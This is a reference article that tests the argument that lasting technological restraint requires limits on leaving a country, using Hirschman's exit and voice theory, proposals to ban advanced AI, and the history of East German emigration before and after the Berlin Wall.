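# Technological restraint and the freedom to leave

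## The argument that restraint requires limits on leaving

Technological restraint is a society's lasting decision not to develop or use a technology that it could have. A state practises restraint when it gives up a weapon it knows how to build or forbids a medical procedure its doctors could perform. A two-year pause while engineers fix a fault does not count, because it is temporary. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and emerging technology, defined the term in nearly the same way in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

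Restraint seldom happens everywhere at once. When one society gives up a technology and its neighbours keep it, the neighbours may grow richer or offer careers that no longer exist at home, and people and money can move there. Most liberal states let their citizens go, and international law recognises a right to leave. But there is an argument that a society serious about restraint cannot let people leave freely for long.

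1. Restraint costs the society income or opportunity.
2. The gap between that society and the ones that keep the technology grows over time.
3. The people and the owners of capital with most to gain elsewhere leave first.
4. Their leaving causes drain (the society loses what they contributed), transfer (they advance the renounced technology abroad), or both.
5. Nothing short of restricting exit stops them.

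The conclusion is that lasting restraint requires exit restrictions, meaning rules that forbid people or capital to leave, make leaving more costly, or require permission to leave. This follows only if the losses are also large enough to make restraint fail, since a society can lose some of its people every year and carry on as before. Each premise is a factual claim that may be true for one technology and false for another, so the rest of this reference tests the premises against historical cases and current proposals.

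### Exit, voice and loyalty

The idea that the people with most to gain leave first draws heavily on the economist Albert O. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what happens when a firm, an association or a state gets worse. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, protest or vote for something better, which he called voice. People can exit on their own without anyone's agreement, while voice usually works only if others join in. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay when they would gain by leaving, and it gives voice time to work.

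Hirschman thought economists put too much trust in exit. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which lost freight to lorries even on long hauls, where trains should have had the advantage, and still did not improve. Public money covered the losses, so losing customers caused little alarm, and the shippers who would have complained loudest had already switched to lorries. He saw the same pattern in schools. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have fought to improve it. In general, the members who care most about quality leave first, and the organisation loses their voice. It then declines further with less resistance, and more members leave.

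Hirschman's argument applies only partly to restraint. The parents in his example want the school to be good, but most people who leave a restraining society over the technology want the restraint to end, so their departure removes opposition to it. A country could become poorer while growing more united behind its ban. Hirschman's spiral would still affect other institutions if the people leaving were the engineers, doctors and taxpayers those institutions depended on.

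Hirschman inferred that limits on exit can do good, because people who cannot leave have reason to organise. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, criticised this inference and welcomed the wider exit options of the digital age. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa defended Hirschman against political scientists who attribute all influence to easy exit, arguing that limits on exit lead people to act collectively. On Schoppa's account, the people in the weakest position are those for whom leaving is difficult but possible, because they cannot credibly threaten to go and are not desperate enough to organise.

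If Schoppa is right, a closed border poses a risk to restraint that the five premises leave out, because the people it holds back have the strongest motive to campaign for repeal. A government that wanted to keep both the ban and the closed border would be tempted to silence them too. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman returned to exit and voice in East Germany, where the government restricted both. Moderate barriers to leaving might produce less trouble, for the uncomfortable reason that people who face them tend to stay quiet.

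### When the thing people leave is a state

The 1970 book dealt only briefly with countries. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) took up the subject, beginning with societies that had no state. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had reported in 1944 that among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families unhappy with a chief joined another band, and bands formed and dissolved within months. Hirschman thought that this habit reinforces itself, because people who settle disputes by walking away have little use for politics and no central authority develops. He even suggested that a state cannot exist if leaving is almost effortless and citizens routinely leave when dissatisfied.

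Capital became mobile before most people did. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace. It made sudden seizures by the sovereign useless, he argued, and so forced rulers to govern better. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is necessarily a citizen of the country where the land lies, while the owner of movable capital is "a citizen of the world" and will move it to escape a burdensome tax. Both men thought the threat of exit disciplined bad governments.

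Hirschman was less optimistic about modern capital flight. He noted that it often follows attempts to tax the privileged or spread the gains from growth more evenly, and that it can block such reforms or at least make them more expensive. Technological restraint is vulnerable in the same way. An investor who moves money out of a country because it has banned a profitable technology is reacting to the lost profit, whatever the merits of the ban. A legislature that expects investors to leave may never pass such a ban.

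The case for exit restrictions is stronger for a small state that restrains a technology on its own than for a large one. Hirschman argued that owners of capital in the largest countries feel they have nowhere else to go, and they put their effort into influencing opinion and policy. A small country is more exposed because a large neighbour can easily absorb an outflow that the small country cannot spare.

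Emigration can also steady a government. Nineteenth-century European states let enormous numbers of people leave, including many socialists, anarchists and would-be revolutionaries. Hirschman cited a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War that found an inverse relation between emigration and the socialist vote. He conjectured that emigration made it safer for European states to extend the vote to those who remained, though he had looked for research on the connection and found none. A society that renounces a technology might benefit in the same way from letting its most determined dissenters leave and practise it elsewhere.

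Ireland is Hirschman's example of a state that faced a damaging outflow and did not close its borders. Between 1956 and 1961 about 15 of every 1,000 residents left each year, mostly for British cities, and Irish politicians began to speak of a dying country. In 1958 they adopted, without opposition, a national economic plan meant to develop the country and keep people in it. Foreign capital arrived, industry grew, and emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. East Germany, with a comparable problem, built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Ireland's experience is evidence against the premise that only exit restrictions work, but it is not decisive. Hirschman left open how much of the fall came from the plan and how much from a weakening British economy that needed fewer workers. Ireland was also free to use any technology it liked to catch up, unlike a state practicing technological restraint.

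People also stay in a country for reasons other than income. Hirschman suggested that small states keep their mobile citizens by offering public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as equality, a long record of peace, secure rights, and the pleasure of understanding a complicated little country that baffles foreigners. If each country excelled at something different and its people valued that thing most, free movement would threaten no country. Technological restraint could be a good of this kind. People who think a technology is degrading or dangerous may accept a lower income to live where it is absent, and some may immigrate for that reason. Hirschman doubted his own solution, since one country often leads in wealth, power and opportunity at once, and people elsewhere tend to adopt its standards. A powerful technology would make such a lead more likely.

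In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach gives a stricter version of the choice that rulers face. Exit is costly in the model, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Members who have incurred the cost of developing voice receive a share of the surplus that everyone gains when exit does not occur. A restraining government will find it difficult to choose such a policy, because the one that would most please the people about to leave is an end to the restraint, and it has to offer them something else.

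### How large a gap, and for how long

The second premise says that the gap grows, and much of the argument depends on that growth. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that a person leaves when income abroad divided by income at home exceeds a threshold. Part of the threshold reflects the difficulty of moving (fares, a new language, a professional licence that isn't valid abroad), and the rest reflects loyalty. One person has a threshold of 1.5 and will leave once income abroad is more than 50% higher than income at home. A more rooted neighbour has a threshold of 2.0.

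If the ratio starts at 1 and grows at a constant yearly rate *g*, it reaches a threshold *T* after ln *T* / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2% a year, it passes 1.5 after about 20 years and 2.0 after about 35. With a one-off gap of 30%, the ratio jumps to 1.3 and stays there, so neither person ever leaves.

| Path of the ratio (illustrative) | Passes 1.5 after | Passes 2.0 after |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gap of 30%, no growth afterwards | never | never |
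| Starts at 1, grows 1% a year | about 41 years | about 70 years |
| Starts at 1, grows 2% a year | about 20 years | about 35 years |
| Starts at 1, grows 4% a year | about 10 years | about 18 years |
| One-off gap of 30%, then grows 2% a year | about 7 years | about 22 years |

It matters whether restraint lowers the level of income or its growth rate. A fixed penalty that raises someone's threshold for leaving from 1.5 to 2.0 will keep that person permanently if the gap is a one-off 60%, but will only delay departure by about 15 years if the ratio grows 2% a year. If the gap compounds without end, every fixed penalty eventually fails and only a rising penalty or a prohibition can keep people from leaving, which is the best support for the fifth premise. Departures can also hasten further departures. If the loss of the first group raised the ratio's growth from 2% to 3% a year, the second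 group would leave after about 30 years instead of 35.

However, two per cent a year is roughly the whole long-run growth rate of income per head in the United States, so a society would fall behind that fast only if its own growth stopped while everyone else's continued. Giving up one technology rarely stops growth, because the society still trades, imports ideas, and adopts the technologies it has not renounced. Advanced AI is the obvious possible exception, because many people who fear it also expect safe systems to bring tremendous scientific progress and wealth, as Verfassungsblog reported of longtermist thinkers.

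Averages also hide the people who matter most to the argument. If a specialist earned three times what her next-best occupation pays, her own ratio jumps from about 1 to about 3 on the day the ban takes effect. She has a reason to leave that year, while a baker in the same town may never have one. The third premise can therefore be true even when the economy as a whole loses almost nothing.

### What leaves, and what the restraint is for

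Drain and transfer are easy to confuse because the same departure can cause both. Drain is the loss to the home economy, while transfer is the contribution to the renounced technology abroad. Ten thousand departing bakers and nurses cause a large drain and no transfer. A single weapons designer who takes a job with a foreign programme causes a drain too small to measure, but possibly a very serious transfer. The same distinction applies to capital. Savings moved into foreign government bonds are lost to the home economy but do little to advance the renounced technology, whereas the same money invested in a foreign laboratory advances it a great deal.

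How much a transfer matters depends on what the society wanted from its restraint. Domestic restraint aims only to stop a practice at home. If a country forbids a procedure because its citizens do not want their own hospitals to perform it, the ban succeeds even if a clinic across the border performs the procedure daily. The country may regret losing its doctors, but that loss is drain, not transfer. Worldwide restraint aims to stop the practice everywhere, usually because the danger crosses borders. An engineered pathogen released abroad, for example, can kill people at home. Each transfer directly sets back a society with this aim, which may find an open border intolerable even while its economy is thriving.

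The argument therefore has two versions, with different weaknesses. The version for domestic restraint depends on drain, which requires a large and growing income gap. The version for worldwide restraint can depend on a few experts and investors instead of the gap, but then it supports controls only on them. If one country imposes those controls alone and others already have the experts and money, it will slow the technology slightly but not stop it.

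### From incentives to closed borders

The fifth premise is vague until one says which restriction it means. The measures open to governments run roughly from mild to severe.

1. **Incentives to stay.** The state pays specialists, funds other research or improves life in general, as Ireland tried to do. Nobody loses any freedom, so these are strictly an alternative to exit restrictions.
2. **Taxes.** An exit tax, which falls due when someone gives up residence or citizenship, raises the cost of going and recovers some revenue.
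3. **Obligations that follow the person.** Citizens or residents may leave, but a duty not to do the forbidden thing binds them wherever they go.
4. **Permission to travel.** Officials decide case by case, often for a listed group such as scientists with access to secrets.
5. **Closed borders.** The state forbids most people to leave and uses force to prevent it.

Capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money or assets across a border, also range from a levy to an outright ban. Severity is a poor guide to usefulness. An exit tax compensates for drain but does almost nothing about transfer, since a specialist who has paid it may work for anyone. An obligation that follows the person targets transfer but does not reduce drain, and it depends on foreign courts and police or on the person's wish to return. A government with a worldwide aim could therefore prefer the third measure to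 the second and never need the fifth.

### Restraint without closed borders

Societies have given up many technologies, and hardly any of those societies stopped their citizens from leaving, which seems to answer the argument that restraint requires such limits. Verfassungsblog published a long list of candidates from Maas's research. By his count, governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, with some 670,000 times the yield of the one used on Hiroshima, was never built, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Maas thinks the list is probably too short. Proposals rejected early are easier to forget than weapons that were built, and later readers tend to assume that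 those proposals would never have worked.

The list shows that restraint is common, but it is weaker evidence about leaving, because only a state could have bought most of these technologies. Cancelling a radiological weapon took nothing from ordinary citizens, created no income gap and left the physicists with plenty of other work. The first two premises are false in such cases, so we can't learn from them whether the fifth would have held. Many of the projects also ended in every country that could have pursued them, so enthusiasts had no other country to move to.

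The longest deliberate ban on Maas's list, however, comes from a country that nobody could legally leave. Maas included the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, for a ban on firearms that he put at 250 years, though historians dispute how complete it was. In the 1630s the same government forbade its subjects to travel abroad, on pain of death, and it kept that rule almost to its end. Fear of Christianity and the wish to control foreign trade explain the closure better than the firearms ban does.

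Civil nuclear power is a fairer test, since it had private investors and paying customers. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the late 1970s as regulation and costs increased. The country probably gave up some growth, but no exodus followed. Other fuels could supply the same electricity, so the loss was spread thinly across everyone's bills and gave only a few specialists a reason to move.

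Advocates of a ban on advanced AI make a similar claim about their proposal. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that American governments already regulate drugs, housing, nuclear generation and even hairdressing, in their view often far too heavily. They argue that a ban on AI research and development could be narrow. It could leave existing chatbots available and allow exemptions for medical AI under supervision, and most people would not notice it because they do not own racks of specialised chips.

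If they are right about the cost, mass emigration is not a worry in the early years. But they want the ban to hold everywhere, which would leave no permissive country to move to. If one country adopted it alone, the gap could widen each time the systems abroad improved. A narrow ban also falls mainly on researchers and investors, who are few, well paid and welcome almost anywhere. Their departure would advance the technology abroad more than that of any other group. In Verfassungsblog, Maas himself warned against relying too heavily on the historical record here. Past restraint was easier where a technology took a long time to assemble and earned nothing in the meantime, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. He judged these features weak or absent in AI.

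## East Germany with an open border, 1949 to 1961

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), was a communist state from 1949 to 1990, next to the larger and richer West Germany. In August 1961 its government built the Berlin Wall to stop its citizens from leaving, which makes it the obvious example for anyone who thinks a society cannot keep an open border with a more attractive neighbour. The twelve years before the Wall are a better test of that idea than the Wall itself. During those years the government tried penalties, concessions, privileges and travel rules while one stretch of border stayed open, and both German states counted the people who left.

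### The way out through Berlin

In 1952 the GDR sealed its 1,378-kilometre border with West Germany, which left Berlin as the last escape route, according to *Flüchtlinge aus der sowjetischen Besatzungszone bzw. der DDR in den Bundesländern* (German History in Documents and Images). Berlin lay well inside East Germany, and the Allies had divided it into four sectors after the Second World War. The boundary between the Soviet sector and the three Western ones stayed open, and about half a million people crossed it every day in one direction or the other. Anyone who wanted to leave for good could take a city train to West Berlin, register at a reception centre and wait for a flight to West Germany.

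East German police had their best chance of stopping people before they reached Berlin, so they searched trains and watched the roads around the city. *Republikflucht* (van Melis and Bispinck, 2006), named after the official term for "flight from the republic", describes how people from Saxony and Thuringia, in the south, got past the patrols. They took a few days' holiday in Mecklenburg, in the north, and bought a ticket home via Berlin.

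### How many people left

The yearly figures below, in thousands of people, come from German History in Documents and Images' *Deutsch-deutsche Übersiedlungsstatistik (1961–1990)*, which lists both Western and East German counts.

| Year | Left, Western count | Left, East German count | Moved into the GDR, East German count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 129 | – | – |
| 1950 | 198 | – | – |
| 1951 | 166 | 136 | 27 |
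| 1952 | 182 | 136 | 24 |
| 1953 | 331 | 270 | 32 |
| 1954 | 184 | 173 | 77 |
| 1955 | 253 | 270 | 73 |
| 1956 | 279 | 316 | 74 |
| 1957 | 262 | 305 | 78 |
| 1958 | 204 | 195 | 55 |
| 1959 | 144 | 120 | 63 |
| 1960 | 199 | 181 | 42 |
| 1961 | 207 | – | 34 |

The Western column adds up to 2.74 million, which matches the commonly cited total of about 2.7 million. The GDR never had more than 19 million inhabitants, so at least 1.7% of the population left in the peak year of 1953.

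Other counts are much higher. Zeitzeugen Brandenburg's *Fluchtbewegung aus der DDR und dem Ostsektor von Berlin 1950 bis 1988* (2025) reproduces Hartmut Wendt's figure of 3,854,552 people for 1950 to 1961. The Western yearly count includes only people who applied for admission or recognition within six months of arriving. About 2.61 million people in Wendt's total (67.7%) had gone through that procedure, which is almost exactly the Western total for the same years. The gap of about 1.2 million therefore consists of people who moved without going through it.

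East German offices also differed among themselves in how they recorded people who disappeared without a forwarding address. Some listed them as having fled, others as having moved within the GDR.

Accounts of the exodus often leave out that people also moved east. The GDR counted about 579,000 arrivals between 1951 and 1961, and van Melis and Bispinck cite research that two-thirds of the people who moved east had left the GDR earlier. Subtracting the arrivals from the Western count of departures for the same years gives a net loss of roughly 1.8 million. That is still a large loss, but many people could reverse their decision to leave, at least while the boundary in Berlin was open.

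### Who left

Each year from 1952 to 1961, between 48% and 53% of those who left were under 25, according to *Die Altersstruktur der Flüchtlinge aus der DDR in die Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, from German History in Documents and Images. The next table gives the main occupational groups from *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*, in the same collection.

| Share of all who left (%) | 1952–57 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | Jan–June 1961 |
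|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and manufacturing | 20.7 | 19.3 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| Trade and commerce | 11.8 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Farming | 7.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Domestic work, health care and personal care | 4.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Technical fields | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Intellectual and artistic fields | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Children and school pupils | 21.0 | 20.2 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
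| Pensioners and retired people | 4.4 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 7.6 | 8.4 |

Industry and farming together supplied between 39% and 47% of the emigrants who had jobs. Time magazine reported in June 1961 that two-thirds of all refugees were workers and peasants, but the table supports that share only if their families, or shop and household workers, are also counted. By either figure, a very large number of ordinary working people left.

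The leadership worried most about losing professionals. Time reported that since 1954 the GDR had lost more than 16,000 engineers, 16,500 schoolteachers, 5,107 doctors, dentists and vets, and 912 university teachers. These roughly 38,500 people were only about one in forty of those who left between 1954 and 1960, but their absence was obvious because a town that lost its only doctor couldn't quickly train another.

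The evidence is mixed both for Hirschman's claim that the people who care most about quality leave first and for the argument's third premise, that the people with most to gain leave first. The occupational table can't settle either question, since it shows the make-up of the emigrants but not of the population they came from. The age figures fit the third premise, because someone of 20 has a whole working life to earn the higher income. The timing of professional departures does not fit it well, because although doctors and engineers had excellent prospects in the West from the start, van Melis and Bispinck report that many doctors left relatively late, after years of special treatment. Between 1957 and 1958 the total outflow fell, while the number of doctors and scientists leaving doubled and the number of teachers leaving rose by a third.

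Government policy explains the order in which groups left better than their potential gains do. Farmers left when the state forced them into collective farms. Junior academics left after new employment rules in 1957–58 tied their careers more closely to politics. In the first half of 1958, 224 university staff fled, compared with 53 a year earlier. Time magazine reported the same pattern, with departures rising in whichever group an unpopular measure had just targeted.

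### What the leadership tried

#### Penalties, 1951 to 1953

The constitution of 1949 gave every citizen the right to emigrate, so the authorities began by charging people who left, or tried to, with other offences. A regulation of January 1951 required anyone moving west to hand in their identity card first. The maximum penalty for failing to do so was three months in prison, raised to three years at the end of 1953. The police acknowledged in an internal memorandum of 1955 that the purpose was to deter flight and had little to do with the cards. In January 1953 the deputy chief of police told his districts to investigate every man they caught trying to leave, looking for tax evasion, illegal weapons or anything else that might support a charge.

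In the summer of 1952 the ruling Socialist Unity Party also introduced confiscation of emigrants' property. Its secretariat ordered officials to move their remaining relatives to other towns, although the published regulation did not mention this.

Applications for admission to West Germany rose from 9,793 in May 1952 to 16,883 in June, just after the border closure, and reached a record in 1953. Most of that increase had causes other than the penalties. In July 1952 the party announced the "construction of socialism", which meant a rush into heavy industry at the expense of consumer goods, forced collectivisation, and prison for workers and engineers whose accidents the courts treated as sabotage. The penalties were not severe enough to outweigh such strong reasons to leave, particularly since they could not be applied to anyone who reached West Berlin. The police also tried taking identity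 cards away from people they suspected of planning to leave, but gave this up after finding that most of them left anyway.

#### Concessions, 1953

In early June 1953 the Soviet leadership forced East Germany to change its policies. It told East German leaders that mass flight was the clearest sign of an unsatisfactory situation, and within days the party announced a "New Course". The government repealed the confiscation rule, promised returning farmers their land or a full substitute, and relaxed its pressure on the churches and small businesses. It also approved many more private trips to West Germany, from 7,840 in the first half of 1953 to 1,081,387 in the second half.

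Emigration still fell sharply. The Western count dropped from 40,381 in June to 17,260 in July and 14,682 in August. Roughly 110,000 people left in the second half of the year, about half as many as in the first. Even if all of them had left on travel permits, nine out of ten permit trips would still have ended with the traveller going home.

Workers rose against the government on 17 June 1953, and Soviet tanks put down the uprising. Hirschman, in his later essay on East Germany, attributed that year's high emigration to the defeat, but van Melis and Bispinck correct him. Most of the year's emigrants had left before the New Course could take effect, and the flow shrank during the weeks when the police were arresting people for the uprising.

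Emigration from each group changed according to what the group had gained from the New Course. The number of farmers leaving fell from 11,613 in 1953 to 2,389 in 1954, and the number of craftsmen leaving fell by half. The number of workers leaving rose by about 7%, from 48,431 to 52,145. Workers had gained the least, since the New Course left in place the higher output quotas that had provoked the uprising.

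The party officially ended the New Course in April 1954, and by 1955 the Western count was back above 250,000. Easier travel may have contributed, because visitors to the West could stay there. Karl Maron, who ran the police and later became interior minister, already suspected in August 1953 that many travellers were using their permits to emigrate legally. He never found a way to avoid angering people by refusing permits without giving them a convenient chance to leave.

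#### Privileges for professionals

From 1951 the party also offered scientists, engineers and doctors individual contracts, higher salaries, better housing and extra food to persuade them to stay. After June 1953 it made Western conferences easier for them to attend. Many doctors left late, which suggests that these incentives worked for a while.

However, the privileges could not make up for political pressure on a profession. When the new rules drove young academics out in 1958, the leadership noticed the shortage and ordered a gentler approach that September. Some privileges even made leaving easier. One highly paid lung specialist had almost unlimited permission to travel, and he used it to move the entire contents of his house to West Germany before moving there himself.

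The GDR also tried to recruit West German specialists by offering newcomers loans and furniture. Few specialists came, and by the end of the 1950s officials were treating new arrivals mainly as a police matter.

#### The passport law of 1957

In December 1957 the government made leaving without permission a crime in its own right, punishable by a fine or up to three years in prison. Preparing to leave became a crime too. In the first two months the police opened 1,095 investigations under the law and arrested 340 people. Officials had already begun to refuse more applications to travel west, and the refusal rate rose from 0.1% in the first quarter of 1957 to 38.9% in December.

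This time repression reduced the total number of people leaving. The Western count fell by 22% in 1958 and another 29% in 1959. Van Melis and Bispinck attribute much of the fall to the law and the travel refusals, but note that life was also improving. By the GDR's own figures, industrial output rose by 8% in 1957 and 12% in the first half of 1958, and food rationing ended that spring.

The law was least effective on doctors and scientists, the people the state most wanted to keep. Their departures doubled in the same year. They had less to fear from the law because Western employers could compensate them for whatever they lost by leaving, and the route through Berlin was still open.

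#### 1960 and 1961

The party's own programme caused departures to rise again. In July 1958 it promised to overtake West German living standards and complete the transition to socialism, and it resumed collectivising farms and expropriating businesses. Food supplies worsened, and by the Western count about 199,000 people left in 1960, 38% more than the year before.

The secret police used their whole network of informers to try to stop people from leaving. One agent questioned new arrivals at the West Berlin reception centre about who had helped them and who else was planning to leave. He passed on at least 650 names between 1958 and 1961. In a single year of that period, roughly 200,000 people left.

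Mild restrictions could also cause departures, because they suggested that worse ones would follow. Limbach (2011) found in *Unsettled Germans* that rumours that the East was about to "shut the gate" affected how many refugees registered in the West at several points in the 1950s. In 1955, the police department responsible for passports and registration warned that requiring permits for moves to West Berlin might increase the number of people fleeing. A government that plans to restrict exit has to expect some people to leave as soon as they suspect it.

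### What the exodus cost

Ulbricht, the party leader, said in 1961 that emigration and other Western activities in West Berlin cost the GDR a billion marks a year. He was blaming the West for his country's shortages, so he had a motive to choose a large number, and the figure covers more than emigration. Van Melis and Bispinck describe an enormous loss of knowledge and future capacity, visible in individual factories and universities as well as in the whole economy. They quote another historian, Patrick Major, on the resulting vicious circle, in which departures weakened the economy and so caused more departures. The argument for exit restrictions implies the same circle. Time magazine blamed the labour shortage for much of the decision to close East Germany's aircraft industry.

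Corey Ross's *Before the Wall* (2002) traces how the exodus also undermined the regime's authority at home, and how people who stayed used the possibility of leaving to improve their own position. Another of Ross's studies takes its title from such a threat, roughly "otherwise I shall feel obliged to move to the West as well". These people used the threat of exit to strengthen their voice, which supports the political scientists whom Schoppa criticised for attributing influence to easy exit. Historians have argued that the open border restrained the dictatorship even in its harshest years. A government practising technological restraint would face similar bargaining. An engineer who can credibly threaten to leave may obtain a higher salary, and perhaps also an exemption from the ban.

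### The decision to close Berlin

Local officials had been suggesting a closed border for years. In 1955 the personnel manager of a Magdeburg engineering works said that he could not hold anyone who wanted to go, and that it would be sensible to seal the frontiers. The leadership hesitated because Berlin's status involved all four occupying powers, so closing the sector boundary risked an international crisis. A wall would also be a public admission that socialism could not keep its own citizens.

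Harrison (2011) argues in *Driving the Soviets up the Wall* that the East Germans pushed a reluctant Soviet leadership into agreeing to close the border. As van Melis and Bispinck summarise her account, the exodus gave Ulbricht leverage because his state's weakness threatened Moscow. On 15 June 1961, Ulbricht said publicly that nobody intended to build a wall. On the night of 12 to 13 August, a weekend in the summer holidays, police and workers' militias closed the border with barbed wire, and a concrete wall followed within days.

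The size of the outflow only partly explains the decision to close the border. By the Western count, the GDR, with about 17 million people, lost roughly 12 or 13 per 1,000 a year between 1956 and 1961, slightly less than Ireland did with its borders open. The Irish government could regard emigration as a failure of economic policy and change the policy. East Germany was competing with another German state for recognition as a legitimate government, and each departure weakened its claim. Its leaders also knew from 1953 which concessions would slow emigration, but they were unwilling to make them permanent because that would have meant giving up the society they were trying to build.

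### Where the analogy fails

East Germany wanted the same machines and consumer goods as West Germany but failed to produce enough of them, so its whole economy fell behind. Because it did not renounce a technology, its case tests only the version of the argument about drain and offers little evidence about the danger of what experts might build abroad. Time reported that 17 senior engineers had left a hydraulics plant in Saxony with all the blueprints. They certainly transferred know-how, but West German industry hardly depended on it.

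Many people were also fleeing the government itself, so it is impossible to say how many would have left over the income gap alone. West Germany gave the permit that recognised a political emergency to only 14.2% of the refugees it admitted between July 1953 and the end of 1961. That figure understates the role of politics, because the permit brought welfare privileges that officials had a financial reason to limit. A shopkeeper whom the state had driven out of business had a single motive that was both economic and political. One doctor wrote in a farewell letter that he could no longer bear the state presuming to think for its citizens. Citizens of a democracy that banned a technology by vote would have much less reason to leave on such grounds, although a researcher whose life's work had become illegal might well feel as the doctor did.

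Leaving was also easy. The emigrants spoke the language of the country they moved to, often had relatives there, and counted as its citizens from the day they arrived. West German officials turned back almost nobody. Limbach shows, however, that the newcomers went through medical examinations and interviews with the intelligence services of three countries, usually spent at least three weeks in reception camps, and met a public that suspected them of being criminals or communist agents. Still, few emigrants anywhere have had so little to overcome, and for a young East German the difficulty of moving added almost nothing to the threshold for leaving.

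Most societies that might renounce a technology would not be in East Germany's position, but some would come close. Citizens of European Union countries may live and work in any other member state, though usually in another language. Specialists in a renounced technology face the lowest barriers, since they often work in English already and foreign employers will arrange their visas. Leaving could be nearly as easy for them as it was for an East German doctor, while a baker in their country would have to learn a language and find a job without help.

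The other large difference is in what a government can offer the people it wants to keep. In 1953 the GDR persuaded most of its farmers to stay by easing the pressure on them, but its plan for society required collective farms, so the offer could not last. A state that has banned one technology can leave farmers, doctors and most engineers alone for as long as it likes. The only people it can't satisfy this way are those who want to work on the technology or invest in it.

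## East Germany behind the Wall, 1961 to 1989

The Berlin Wall stopped the exodus. About 200,000 people left East Germany in 1960, but the yearly figure fell below 20,000 during the 1960s, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*. Most people allowed to leave were of retirement age, so the state lost little labour and no longer had to pay their pensions. The GDR lasted another 29 years, more than twice as long as it had existed with an open border in Berlin.

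### A stable workforce and a lasting gap

After the Wall was built, the GDR kept the young workers, doctors and engineers it had trained. Living standards rose during the 1960s, and planners no longer had to guess how many workers would leave. Living standards had already begun to improve before 1961, so the Wall was only partly responsible for the rise.

The GDR never caught up with West Germany. Workers who could neither leave nor strike often ignored work rules instead, and a government that remembered the uprising of 1953 was reluctant to press them. Most estimates put output per worker in 1989 at well under half the West German level. That October the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that halting the growth of foreign debt would require cutting living standards by 25–30% in 1990. Later calculations put the debt lower than he believed, but the leaders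 had only his figures at the time.

The closed border therefore ended the mass departures but didn't remove people's reasons for leaving. *Why Did East Germany Deter Emigration Through Imprisonment?* reports that the authorities jailed more people for trying to escape when West Germany's economic prospects improved. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a growing gap eventually outweighs any fixed penalty. But more people probably tried to escape in those years, so arrests would have risen even if policy had stayed the same.

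### Deaths at the border

At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989, according to Chronik der Mauer's *Victims at the Wall*. The research project behind this figure checked 576 suspected cases. The count includes people whom guards shot, people who drowned or fell while escaping, and border soldiers who died during other people's escapes. Another 251 travellers died before, during or after checks at the Berlin crossings, most of them from heart attacks.

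Berlin prosecutors counted only proven deaths by violence, but they covered the whole East German border. Their table, which the schoolbook publisher Klett reproduces, lists 169 such deaths from 13 August 1961 onwards, 33 of them from mines. It also lists 101 deaths before that date, so the border was already dangerous while the route through Berlin was open. The head of Berlin's private Wall museum gives a much higher total of 1,347 deaths between 1945 and 1989, according to stol.it's *Berliner Mauer umstrittene Opferzahlen*. That total is disputed and includes suicides among border guards.

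In February 1989, Chris Gueffroy, aged 20, became the last person to be shot dead at the Wall. The friend who had tried to escape with him received a three-year prison sentence that May, less than six months before the border opened.

Guarding the border also took labour that the economy needed. In a country of fewer than 17 million people, the border troops had more than 40,000 soldiers in the 1980s. The Stasi, the secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff by 1989, though much of their work had nothing to do with the border.

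### Prisoners for sale

From 1963 the GDR sold political prisoners to West Germany. Raschka's *Freikauf politischer Häftlinge 1963–1989* (2003) describes how the trade began with eight prisoners at 40,000 West German marks each, in cash. Later West Germany paid in goods. From 1977 the standard price was 96,000 marks, but the GDR could charge much more for someone with a long sentence or a good education. Between 1964 and 1989 it received goods worth 3.4 billion marks for about 32,000 prisoners, or roughly 106,000 marks each. The Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows* gives a slightly higher total of 33,755 people.

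East Germany charged more for educated prisoners, which recovered part of what it had spent on training them. But the sales also made prison less frightening. The parents of the novelist Constanze Neumann spent a year and a half in East German prisons before West Germany bought their freedom. Many people who wanted to leave might have accepted a similar prison term in exchange for getting out. In February 1987 the head of the Stasi's criminal investigation department conceded that the sales had largely destroyed the deterrent effect of prison sentences.

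### Permission to leave

More people applied openly to emigrate, especially after the GDR signed the Helsinki accords of 1975, an East–West agreement that included promises on family reunification. Applicants risked losing their jobs and sometimes going to prison. In 1984 the government let more than 30,000 people go, hoping to clear the backlog, but the approvals encouraged others to apply. By the summer of 1989 more than 100,000 people were waiting for an answer.

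Officials chose carefully among people who applied to leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* draws on more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications. Active opponents of the government were more likely than others to get permission because the state wanted them gone, although officials also punished them for applying. Pensioners had better chances too, while professionals such as doctors had worse ones because the state wanted to keep them.

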